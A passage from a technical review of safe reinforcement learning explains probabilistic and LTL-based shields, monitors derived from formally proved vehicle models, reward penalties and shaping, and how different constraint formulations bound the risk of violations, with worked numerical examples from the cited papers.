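A designer who accepts some risk can replace "may lead outside" with a probability. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and the safest available actions from then on. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits only the least risky one.

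We can calculate these risks for the vehicle with unreliable brakes by working back from the end of the track. At (10, 4), braking has a risk of 5.4% and holding the speed has a risk of 34%, because it leads to (6, 4). The table compares the shields at speed 4.

| Action at speed 4 | Shortest distance, reliable brakes | Shortest distance, brakes fail 10% of the time, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 6 | 11 |
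| Hold speed | 10 | 15 |
| Accelerate | 15 | 22 |

Pranger and Könighofer's software computes such a shield from a written transition model, a safety formula and a threshold. They tested it on a grid where an agent may slip into lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent fell in only a few times during training. An agent without a shield learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept falling in. The software has to list every state, which restricts it to small problems.

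An earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), sets the threshold relative to the safest action. It permits an action if its risk multiplied by δ is no greater than the lowest risk available. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. At least one action always passes, even when every action is dangerous. But if any action has no risk, only riskless actions pass, so the stationary vehicle is stuck again.

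Jansen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only ten steps ahead. A vehicle that starts moving at least ten cells from the end can't crash within ten steps if it tries to brake from then on, so its risk counts as zero. They also leave out anything irrelevant to safety. In Pac-Man, the uneaten dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player, and dropping them reduces the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its average score. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player.

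### Why small risks add up

A threshold on each action's risk does not limit the total risk. Suppose the vehicle makes 20 stops and the shield allows a 5% crash risk on each approach. If the vehicle takes that risk every time, it complies with the shield but has a 64% chance of crashing at least once.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is no perfect remedy. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right, each side offers one harmless action and one that leads to certain failure, and the designer allows an overall failure probability of 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action only on the left or only on the right is acceptable, but one that chooses it on both sides always fails.

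Now suppose the agent goes left and chooses the fatal action. The shield can't tell from the run so far what the agent would have done on the right. If it allows the fatal action on both sides, it permits the policy that always fails, but if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with an acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues generalize this argument to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of zero the conflict disappears, and the absolute shield is both safe and as permissive as possible.

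They propose building a shield from choices that the agent has made or proposed, adding each choice to the permitted list only if the worst total risk stays within the limit. In a power-management task, an agent trained without regard to safety failed with probability 47.9%. With a limit of 1%, a shield that checked each action separately blocked nothing, so the failure probability did not change. The new shield reduced it to 1% while allowing 79% of the agent's choices. An absolute shield allowed 77%, so tolerating some risk gave the agent very little extra freedom in this task. The difference was much larger in a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, where the new shield allowed 66% of choices and the absolute shield allowed 21%.

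Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a budget for the total probability of violation. With each action, the agent also chooses how to divide the remaining budget among the possible next states, and the expected budget after the step may not exceed the budget before it. In the coin-toss example, an agent with a budget of 50% could assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right, or the reverse. The agent commits to this division before the coin lands, which provides the information that the shield in Heck and colleagues' proof lacks. Under stated conditions, every policy that stays within the budget is safe, and every safe policy fits some division of the budget.

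Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also account for uncertainty about the probabilities by building the shield for the worst values within confidence intervals. If engineers test the brakes 100 times and see ten failures, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. The crash probability from (6, 4) could then be anywhere from 18% to 54%. In their experiments, these shields kept to the limit, while shields built from single best estimates often broke it when data were scarce. The method is more cautious, however, and in one version of Pac-Man with too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

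### Rules about sequences

The rules so far have forbidden certain states, but many practical rules concern the order or duration of events, which the current state may not show. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank whose inlet valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The water level and the valve's position do not show how long ago the valve last moved.

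Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such rules. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). With steps of one second, half of the valve rule is:

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must remain closed for the two steps after that. A program can translate this formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads each event:

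| Automaton state | Next state if the valve is closed | Next state if the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed, two seconds left | Open |
| Closed, two seconds left | Closed, one second left | Error |
| Closed, one second left | Closed, free to open | Error |
| Closed, free to open | Closed, free to open | Open |

The designer then runs the automaton alongside the tank and treats each combination of tank state and automaton state as a single state. The unsafe set contains every combination that includes "Error". The combined state records the history needed to check the rule, so the deletion procedure works as before.

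Computing the shield can also reveal restrictions that nobody wrote down. The tank must stay below 100 litres, and up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add as much as 6 litres if nothing flows out, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Once closed, it must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 1 litre per second may flow out, so the shield allows closing it only when at least 4 litres remain.

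This translation works for safety formulas, meaning formulas whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "Eventually reach the goal" is not one, because a run that has not reached the goal might still reach it later.

### The original shields for learning agents

The water tank example comes from Alshiekh and colleagues, who brought shields into reinforcement learning by adapting a 2015 idea from Bloem and others for enforcing rules on running systems. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment picks what happens next, within the limits of the description, and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if it never breaks the rule. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the safe set consists of those from which the controller can win whatever the environment does.

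A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by replacing a forbidden choice with a permitted one. Replacing actions works with agents that cannot take a list as input, but the designer must decide what reward to assign to the rejected action. It may receive a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. With either choice of reward, the final policy may still choose forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

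Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game *Seaquest*. All the reported times for computing a shield were two seconds or less. The shielded agents obeyed the rules throughout training, and most learned faster than agents without shields. In *Seaquest*, where the agent controls a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

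If the tank does something that the description rules out, the game counts as a win for the controller, and the shield's guarantees no longer hold. A later section covers how to repair a shield in that case, along with other errors in the dynamics.

### Charging for violations

An automaton can also produce a cost. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PPO-LTL, which combines LTL rules with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

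Each rule becomes an automaton that tracks the agent during training. When the agent breaks a rule, that rule's automaton issues a cost, with a weight the designer chose for that rule, and the program adds up the costs from all the rules. As with the self-driving car's collision fine, the weight of the total cost against the reward rises during training while the average cost is over its limit and falls while it is under. The automata can also track goals such as "eventually reach the destination", for which the cost continues until the agent gets there.

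This design needs a way to recognise events such as collisions but, unlike a shield, no description of the dynamics. It doesn't guarantee safety, and the penalty may come late. For the vehicle on the track, an automaton for the rule "never pass the end" would penalise the agent when the vehicle passes the end, up to three steps after it entered (5, 4) and a crash became unavoidable. The agent has to learn by trial and error which earlier action led to the penalty. A designer with a transition table could instead penalise the action that took the agent out of the safe set.

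Zhang and colleagues tested PPO-LTL in the driving simulator CARLA, training each method three times for 100,000 steps. The table gives averages and, where reported, the spread between runs.

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 8.0 |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 | 164.3 |
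| PPO-LTL, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 154.3 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 10.0 |
| Collision cost only, loose limit | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 | 9.3 |

The strict version's collision rate is 45% lower than that of PPO alone, but with three runs and such wide spreads, chance could easily produce this gap. The strict version also has far more collisions than PPO alone, despite having the lowest collision rate. The gain in route completion under the relaxed limit is clearer, though even that agent covered less than a quarter of its route.

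The last row is the most important for judging the value of temporal logic. The agent in that row was penalized only for collisions and had no rules about sequences. On average, it did about as well as the relaxed version of PPO-LTL, although its route completion varied enormously between runs.

In a second environment, where a robot moves among coloured zones, PPO alone hit walls at a rate of 3.7%, compared with 4.3% and 4.7% for the two versions of PPO-LTL. But wall collisions are a poor test of rules such as "avoid blue until green". Zhang and colleagues report that a standard constrained agent without LTL rules earned the highest reward in this environment but had a violation cost of 56.98. They do not give a matching figure for PPO-LTL alongside it, so readers cannot tell how much better PPO-LTL followed the rules. Monitoring the rules added only about 4% to training time in this environment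 and less than 1% in CARLA.

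## From a proved model of a vehicle to a reward penalty

A vehicle has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so no table can list its transitions. A designer who has the equations of motion can still penalise a dangerous decision when the agent makes it, seconds before the violation. Qian and Mitsch gave an early complete example in 2023. They converted a proved model of a train into a formula, turned the formula into a number and used that number in the reward of a driving agent.

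### The model as a program

In a hybrid system, discrete control decisions alternate with continuous motion. A hybrid program describes such a system in a small programming language. The train model uses the symbols from the earlier braking calculation, including the speed limit d beyond point e, and adds c, the desired cruising speed.

| Part | Program | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed controller | `(?v ≤ c; a := *; ?−B ≤ a ≤ A) ∪ (?v ≥ c; a := *; ?−B ≤ a ≤ 0)` | Below cruising speed, choose any acceleration the machine allows; above it, do not accelerate |
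| Override | `if (e − p ≤ S) then a := −B` | Brake fully if e is too close |
| Motion | `t := 0; {p' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}` | Follow the equations of motion for at most ε seconds |

The symbol `:=` sets a variable, and `a := *` sets `a` to any number. A question mark denotes a test that discards every run where the condition is false, and ∪ denotes a free choice between two alternatives. The three parts repeat any number of times. The override distance S is the one derived earlier for a controller that acts at intervals.

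The speed controller is designed to allow a range of accelerations, without accounting for comfort or energy use. A single proof therefore covers every controller that stays within that range, including a neural network not yet trained.

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for statements about hybrid programs. In this language, [α]P means that P is true after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. The safety claim for the train has this form:

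initial condition → [repeat (control; motion)] safe

Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many runs. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true through each cycle and implies safety. For the train, the invariant is the earlier braking condition, v² − d² ≤ 2B(e − p), and the override preserves it by braking fully whenever the train is within S of e.

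### From the proof to a formula over measurements

The proof concerns the program, while a real vehicle runs different software and may have worn brakes. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this gap with monitors, which are formulas that a computer evaluates on measured states. The simplest monitor, which checks the safety condition itself, would raise the alarm too late. In the paper's water tank example, it would do so only once the tank had overflowed.

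ModelPlex compares two measurements instead, and asks whether some run of the proved program leads from the earlier one to the later one. In the logic, this is ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺), where x stands for the variables before the run and x⁺ for the values measured afterwards. Evaluating the expression directly would mean solving differential equations and trying every possible choice while the vehicle is moving. A theorem prover therefore does this work in advance and reduces the expression to ordinary arithmetic. For the motion part of the train model, the arithmetic is

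v⁺ = v + at and p⁺ = p + vt + at²/2, with 0 ≤ t ≤ ε and no negative speeds

A vehicle that brakes at 3 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second should, after 0.1 seconds, be 1.985 metres farther on and moving at 19.7 metres per second. The monitor needs some tolerance for effects that the model neglects. Mitsch and Platzer also show how easily a person could get the translation wrong. For example, someone might see `t := 0` in the program and check that t is 0, although the clock has advanced by the time of the later measurement.

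ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. A model monitor checks whether the last observed movement fits the model. A controller monitor checks whether the proved controller could have chosen the current action. A prediction monitor checks whether the action would stay safe until the next decision even if the real motion differs from the model by up to a stated amount.

Qian and Mitsch use the controller monitor. Their penalty therefore judges the agent's decisions and does not test whether the vehicle responds as the model predicts, a problem that a later section takes up. Their formula permits an action in any of three cases:

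- **Cruising:** the speed is at most c, the acceleration is between −B and A, and e is more than S away.
- **Slowing:** the speed is at least c, the acceleration is between −B and 0, and e is more than S away.
- **Override:** the acceleration is exactly −B, and e is at a distance of S or less.

For a car on a road, c is the current speed limit, d is the next limit and e is the position of the sign where the next limit begins. Suppose a car is driving at 80 km/h towards a 40 km/h zone, with A and B both 3 metres per second squared and a decision every 0.1 seconds. Braking from 80 to 40 km/h takes 61.7 metres, and the allowance for one interval of full acceleration adds 4.5 metres. The formula therefore requires full braking from about 66 metres before the sign, unless the car has already slowed down.

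### A number for each decision

A true-or-false monitor signals that the agent made a mistake but not how large it was. Qian and Mitsch therefore give each formula a numerical margin, using rules borrowed from work on temporal logic. The margin of an inequality is the amount by which it holds, and is negative if the inequality fails. Conditions joined by "and" get the smallest of their margins, because all of them must hold. Conditions joined by "or" get the largest, because only one must hold.

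An equality such as a = −B needs different treatment because its margin would be 0 even when the agent complies. Taking the minimum would then hide every other quantity in the same case. Qian and Mitsch therefore ignore an equality that holds and use the other conditions. If the equality fails, the margin is minus the size of the error.

The table applies these rules to the car at 80 km/h, still in the 80 km/h zone.

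| Distance to the 40 km/h sign | Chosen acceleration (m/s²) | Margin | What the margin measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 1 | −1.2 | Metres past the point where the override begins |
| 50 m | 1 | −4 | Difference from full braking, in m/s² |
| 50 m | −2 | −1 | Difference from full braking, in m/s² |
| 65 m | −3 | 1.2 | Metres past the point where the override begins |
| 50 m | −3 | 16.2 | Metres past the point where the override begins |

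The last row shows that a positive margin does not guarantee safety. At 50 metres, the car is too close to slow down in time and will pass the sign at 50 km/h even under full braking. The action passes the monitor because the proved controller would also brake fully in that position. The proof covers only vehicles that have stayed within the invariant since the start, and a penalty cannot keep an agent there.

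Once the car is in the 40 km/h zone, the formula is even more lenient. A car that holds a steady 50 km/h satisfies the slowing case, because its speed is above c and its acceleration is not positive. In the train model, c is a cruising speed to return to, with no deadline, whereas a speed limit applies at once. If a designer uses c for the speed limit, the resulting rule for cars is therefore incomplete, even though the proof about trains is correct.

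A negative margin can also overstate the danger. At 66 metres and 80 km/h, holding the speed for one step gives a negative margin, but the car would still have 63.8 metres left and needs only 61.7 to stop. Mitsch's later outline of the whole approach, *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, describes a negative margin as meaning that the action will inevitably lead to a violation unless a fallback controller replaces it, which is too strong for this formula.

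### Turning the margin into a penalty

The first variant, the logical constraint reward, does not change the agent's ordinary reward while the monitor is satisfied. When the monitor is violated, the program adds the negative margin to the reward and subtracts a further 1. Accelerating at 1 metre per second squared from 50 metres therefore lowers the reward by 5. Qian and Mitsch give no bonus for positive margins, because the largest margins lie deep inside the safe region and an agent could collect the bonus by driving far too cautiously.

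The fixed penalty of 1 causes a problem in the override case, where the constraint is an equality. An agent that brakes at 2.99 metres per second squared receives a penalty of 1.01, while one that brakes at exactly 3 receives none. A learning agent with continuous actions will seldom brake at exactly 3. It can avoid the penalty more easily by slowing down early and never entering the override region, which results in cautious driving.

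The margins in the table also mix metres with metres per second squared, and the formula compares them directly. With an acceleration of 1, the margin falls to −4 at about 62 metres from the sign and stays there, because from that point the error in acceleration is the smaller number. The proof doesn't establish how many metres should count as much as one metre per second squared, and it doesn't rank the conditions. Qian and Mitsch point out that a car with better brakes than the model assumes would "violate" the model's limits harmlessly, whereas breaking a speed limit would not be harmless.

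So the designer has to rescale the numbers by hand. One of their functions cubes negative margins to penalize violations more heavily, but the effect depends on the unit. If a car is 0.5 metres per second over a limit, cubing cuts the penalty from 0.5 to 0.125. In kilometres per hour the same excess is 1.8, and cubing raises the penalty to 5.8.

The second variant in the experiment rescales only the speed terms. It takes the cube root of excesses below 1 and the cube of excesses above 1, so that both grow. Even then, the overall shortfall does not always grow. Suppose the next sign is far away and the car is over the limit and accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. If it is 0.5 metres per second too fast, rescaling raises the shortfall from 0.5 to 0.79. If it is 2 metres per second too fast, the speed term grows from 2 to 8, but the overall shortfall remains 1, because the slowing case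 fails by only 1 and the "or" rule takes the smallest failure.

### What potential-based shaping preserves

The third variant pays the agent for changes in the margin. If Φ is the margin after the latest action, the extra reward at each step is

γΦ(new) − Φ(old)

This is potential-based shaping, and Qian and Mitsch rely on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, which states that the best policy under the original reward remains the best after shaping. In the discounted sum of the extra rewards over a long run, each margin after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the starting value, which the agent's behaviour can't change.

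Shaping can help an agent find a good policy sooner, but the theorem limits its use for enforcing a safety rule. If the original reward favours speeding, the shaped reward is guaranteed to favour it too.

*LongiControl* (Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues, 2021), the driving simulator that Qian and Mitsch use, penalizes the agent for the difference between its speed and the speed limit, divided by the limit. It also penalizes energy use and sudden changes in acceleration, and adds a penalty of 1 for each step over the limit. Dohmen and colleagues found that an agent trained on the speed difference alone broke limits, because the penalty for driving 5 km/h too fast was the same as for driving 5 km/h too slow. Adding the speeding penalty fixed this.

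Qian and Mitsch replaced the speeding penalty with their own term, so with shaping, the "original reward" contains no direct penalty for speeding. Consider the speed term alone, without discounting, for a car that brakes fully from 80 to 40 km/h. Braking earlier adds a penalty of (80 − v)/80 per step before the sign, and braking later adds (v − 40)/40 per step after it. The two are equal at about 53 km/h, so the best policy enters the 40 km/h zone about 13 km/h too fast, and exact shaping would keep that policy optimal.

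Their version was not exact because it set γ to 1 in the shaping term, while the learning settings taken from *LongiControl* discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. The margins therefore don't cancel completely, and the agent in effect receives 1% of its margin as a reward at every step. This gives it a slight lasting preference for safer decisions, which would not happen if the theorem applied.

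In *HPRS*, a more recent paper on robots, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues also use potential-based shaping and arrange the task requirements in a hierarchy. They report that the rewards earlier methods generated automatically from formal requirements had shortcomings as training signals.

### The driving experiment

The test road had a limit of 50 km/h for the first 250 metres, 80 km/h up to 500 metres, 40 km/h up to 750 metres and 50 km/h after that. The agent chose an acceleration every 0.1 seconds and could see the next two limits from up to 150 metres away. A car at 80 km/h had to start braking for the 40 km/h limit at about the 434-metre mark, well after the sign came into view. The simulator computes each movement with the exact formula for constant acceleration, so the discrepancy between the two coding conventions in the previous section does not arise. The monitor simplifies the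 brakes, though, by using 3 metres per second squared at every speed, while Dohmen and colleagues describe a car whose strongest braking varies with speed.

Qian and Mitsch tested the monitor in two configurations. The normal one requires the car to meet the next limit by the time that limit begins. The other is deliberately odd and requires the car to meet the current limit only by the end of its zone. They included it to show that changing the formula changes what the agent learns.

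| Reward | Configuration | Epochs until training levelled off | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 3,000 | Highest score on the original reward; drove closest to the limits |
| Logical constraint | Normal | 1,250 | Some agents kept to the limits; others broke them where the next limit was lower |
| Logical constraint | Odd | 1,750 | Satisfied the monitor |
| Rescaled speed terms | Odd | 3,000 | Reached 80 km/h at the end of its zone and carried excess speed into the 40 km/h zone |
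| Potential-based shaping | Odd | 2,250 | Satisfied the monitor |

The agent with rescaled speed terms learned roughly what the odd rule encouraged. A car that reaches the 500-metre mark at 80 km/h needs at least 3.7 seconds and another 62 metres to slow to 40 km/h. The odd rule also weakens the two clean results in the table, because an agent that satisfies it has only met each limit by the end of the zone, and the law requires more than that of a driver.

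The faster training is hard to attribute to the new rewards because the original agent also trained with a different learning rate, 0.0001 instead of the 0.00001 used for the others. Qian and Mitsch conclude that the generated rewards roughly matched the safety of hand-tuned ones, a modest result but a useful one if it saves the tuning. The failures under the normal configuration matter more because they occurred where the next limit was lower than the current one, the case that the braking formula was meant to handle. Qian and Mitsch suggest addressing these failures by scaling the penalty more harshly or by using a shield that enforces the same model.

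### Enforcing a proved model from camera images

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues had already built such a shield for agents that see only images. Like Ray and colleagues, they think the right size for a penalty is hard to choose.

Hunt and colleagues' system has two parts, which are prepared separately. An object detector finds the positions of objects that matter for safety, such as obstacles, and a controller monitor derived from a proved model checks each action against those positions. The agent learns from the whole image, so the detector does not need to recognise objects that affect only the reward. To train the detector, they needed only one picture of each object and one background, which they combined into many artificial scenes.

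When the agent picks a forbidden action, the system replaces it with a permitted one chosen at random. If the replacement were always the same, the agent couldn't distinguish the forbidden action from the safe one and would have no reason to avoid it. Hunt and colleagues expect that random replacement will probably teach the agent to avoid forbidden actions, because it makes their outcomes less predictable. They also proved that if the underlying algorithm converges to the best policy, the shielded version converges to the best safe policy.

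They compared the system with plain PPO in four simulated environments. The figures are medians over at least four runs.

| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, shielded | Unsafe actions in training, PPO | Unsafe actions in training, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and avoiding symbols | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Following a car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
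| Cleaning up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new messes. The agent earns a reward for each mess it picks up, so it can earn more by hitting obstacles. The shield blocks this strategy without changing the reward.

The zeros depend on four assumptions. The detector must place every relevant object within a known distance of its true position. The agent must start in a safe state and always have a safe action available. The model of the surroundings must include every movement that can happen, and the model of the controller must cover the agent's actions.

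The assumption about perception seems strong outside a simulator, although Hunt and colleagues call all of these assumptions mild. A bounded error in position is easy to handle, because the monitor can treat every obstacle as that much closer. At 20 metres per second, with the acceleration limits and interval used above, an error of 1 metre raises the required distance from 70.7 to 71.7 metres. But if the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, the error has no bound, so no buffer can make up for it.

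Speed is harder to estimate from images than position is. The braking formula needs both, but the assumption about the detector covers only positions. If a program estimated speed from two pictures taken 0.1 seconds apart, an error of 0.1 metres in the position from each picture could put the estimate off by 2 metres per second. A car moving at 22 metres per second when the program calculates 20 needs 14 metres more to stop than the formula gives.

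### Checking the trained agent

More recent work keeps the proved model but uses it at other stages. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from almost the same train model, but the real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The proof covers every permitted value of θ and φ, and the shield relies only on the braking that the current bounds on these constants guarantee.

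Suppose the full braking command is 3 metres per second squared, and the designer initially knows only that θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.4. The guaranteed braking is then 2 metres per second squared, and a train at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.95 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, the stopping distance falls to 71 metres. The shield thus becomes less restrictive during the journey without a new proof. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic. A second version of the model handles tracks with an unknown, varying slope.

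In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use the monitor after training. They take the controller formula as a specification and prove that the trained neural network satisfies it for every input within the invariant. The original proof then applies to the network, however long the system runs. Methods that simulate the network and the vehicle together usually give guarantees for only a few seconds, which is too short for motorway driving.

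A reward penalty does not provide this. Mitsch proposes using the penalty to steer training, the proof to check the result, and a shield where the proof fails. In tests on aircraft collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues proved some scenarios safe and, in others, mapped the regions where the network chose unsafe actions. A designer could use those regions for retraining or hand them over to a fallback controller. They also applied the method to a cruise-control system that must never hit the car in front. That model assumes the car in front drives at a constant speed, so the proof does not cover braking by that car.

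## Stating the rule as a constraint on the policy

A list of unsafe states does not specify how strictly the agent must avoid them. The designer may want no run to enter an unsafe state, only a few runs to enter one, or the agent to spend little time in such states overall. These are different constraints, and a policy can satisfy one while badly violating another.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common constraints. In the table, an episode is one run with steps t = 0 to T, sₜ is the state at step t and cₜ is the cost, between 0 and 1. E is an average over episodes, P is a probability, and the designer sets the limit d.

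| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γᵗ · (1 if sₜ is unsafe, otherwise 0)] ≤ d |
| Probability of any violation | P(sₜ is unsafe for some t) ≤ d |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t |
| Certain total cost | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 |
| Certain cost at each step, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t |
| Certain cost at each step, varying limit | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t |

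The standard CMDP limits the expected total cost. Barrier functions and shields that allow no risk limit the cost at each step with certainty.

### Equal costs, unequal risks

Suppose policy A is in an unsafe state for one step in every episode. Policy B is in one for ten steps in a tenth of its episodes and stays safe in the rest. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and no discounting, both have an expected total cost of 1, but A breaks the rule with probability 1 and B with probability 0.1. The two policies are equally bad if the harm builds up with time, as with wear on a motor, but A is ten times as bad if the harm comes with the first contact, as when a car hits a pedestrian.

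The expected number of violations does, however, put a ceiling on the probability of any violation. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode, and let V be 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 if not. When N is 0, V is also 0. When N is 1 or more, V is 1. So V never exceeds N, and the same must hold for their averages:

P(any violation) = E[V] ≤ E[N]

A designer who wants a violation probability of at most d can therefore keep the undiscounted expected number of visits at or below d. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because every policy that meets the limit on visits also meets the limit on probability, but not the reverse. Policy B, for example, has a violation probability of 0.1, but it would have to violate in only 1% of episodes to bring its expected visits down to 0.1.

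The expected cost equals the violation probability if the designer assigns a cost only to the first violation in each episode, because N is then 0 or 1. On the frozen lake this happens automatically, since a fall ends the episode. In tasks that continue after a violation, the state must also record whether the agent has already broken the rule. The drawback is that further violations in the same episode add no cost.

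Designers can also go wrong by averaging safety over steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a limit on the probability of a violation with a minimum average share of safe steps, and points out that a good average is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, if episodes last 100 steps, a policy that takes one unsafe step per episode is safe on 99% of its steps but in none of its episodes. To guarantee that 99% of episodes contain no violation, the designer would have to require 99.99% of steps to be safe.

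### Converting one constraint into another

A limit on expected visits to unsafe states is a special case of a limit on expected total cost, with a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Similarly, a fixed limit at each step is a special case of a varying one.

Wachi and colleagues convert the requirement that total cost stay within d with certainty into a limit at each step by tracking the remaining budget, which starts at d. After each step, the program subtracts the cost and divides the result by the discount factor γ, because later costs count for less. With d = 2 and γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 on the first step leaves (2 − 1)/0.9 = 1.11. The total stays within d exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget.

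In principle, the same method converts a limit on expected total cost into limits on the expected cost at each step. But those limits depend on the average cost the policy has already incurred, so the designer cannot set them in advance. Suppose an episode has two steps and the limit on total cost is 1. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 on only one step is acceptable, whichever step it is. Fixed limits that allow for both cases must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow a policy with a total cost of 2.

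### What an expected total can hide

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the agent repeatedly chooses between left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and right, after which nothing more happens. If total damage must stay at or below 5 with probability 1, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay at or below 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step is also optimal. It also earns 5 on average, but does no damage in 17% of episodes and more than 10 units in 13%.

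Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, make the same complaint about CMDPs in general, that an optimal policy may mix rare catastrophes with frequent excessive caution. They propose limiting the expected amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. In the left-right example with a budget of 5, this expected excess is zero for the steady policy and about 2 for the random one. They compared the two kinds of limit on a simulated car that drives to goals among hazards. Under an ordinary limit, the average cost was slightly below the budget, but many episodes exceeded the budget, some by more than a factor of two. When they limited the expected excess instead, it was almost zero, and the return fell relatively little.

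To follow the steady policy, the agent has to count how often it has gone left, which it cannot do from the current state alone. *Saute RL* (2022) solves this by adding the remaining budget to the state. In theory, the agent receives an infinite penalty once it exceeds the budget, so any policy with a finite penalty stays within the budget with certainty. In practice, the program uses a large finite penalty, which is usually but not always a good approximation.

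### Discounted costs

A designer who copies the reward's discount factor into the cost makes later violations count for less, a condition nobody would write into a safety rule. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start.

The usual reason for discounting costs is that it makes learning more stable. *SaFormer* (2023) reports that two existing methods became extremely unstable and broke their limits when costs were not discounted, and blames the kind of value learning they use. The designer then has to translate the limit into discounted terms. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) does this for a permitted rate of violations per step. In a long episode, the discounted limit is approximately

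d = rate / (1 − γ)

so a rate of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 gives a limit of 10. The formula assumes that violations occur evenly over time, and a learning agent has no reason to respect that assumption. An agent that behaves perfectly for 230 steps and then violates the rule at every step has a discounted cost of 9.9, within the limit. An agent that violates the rule on its first 11 steps and never again has a discounted cost of 10.5, over the limit.

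Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting weakens the bound on the violation probability. They spread the permitted probability evenly over the steps and discount each share. For an episode of 500 steps, a permitted probability of 1% and γ = 0.99, the discounted shares add up to a limit of 0.00199. A violation on the last step counts as only 0.0066, so a policy that violates only there can do so in 30% of episodes. With γ = 0.999, the worst case is 1.3%. The designer can restore the 1% guarantee by dividing the limit by 30 for γ = 0.99 or by 1.3 for γ = 0.999, but this makes the agent more cautious.

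*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that if a violation can happen only once per episode, the discounted cost equals the probability of a violation before a random cut-off, which has a 1 − γ chance of coming after each step. At γ = 0.99, the cut-off comes after 100 steps on average. A 1% limit is therefore close to what the designer intended if real runs last about 100 steps, but if they last 10,000, the chance of a violation during a run could be far above 1%.

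### A limit compared with a fixed penalty

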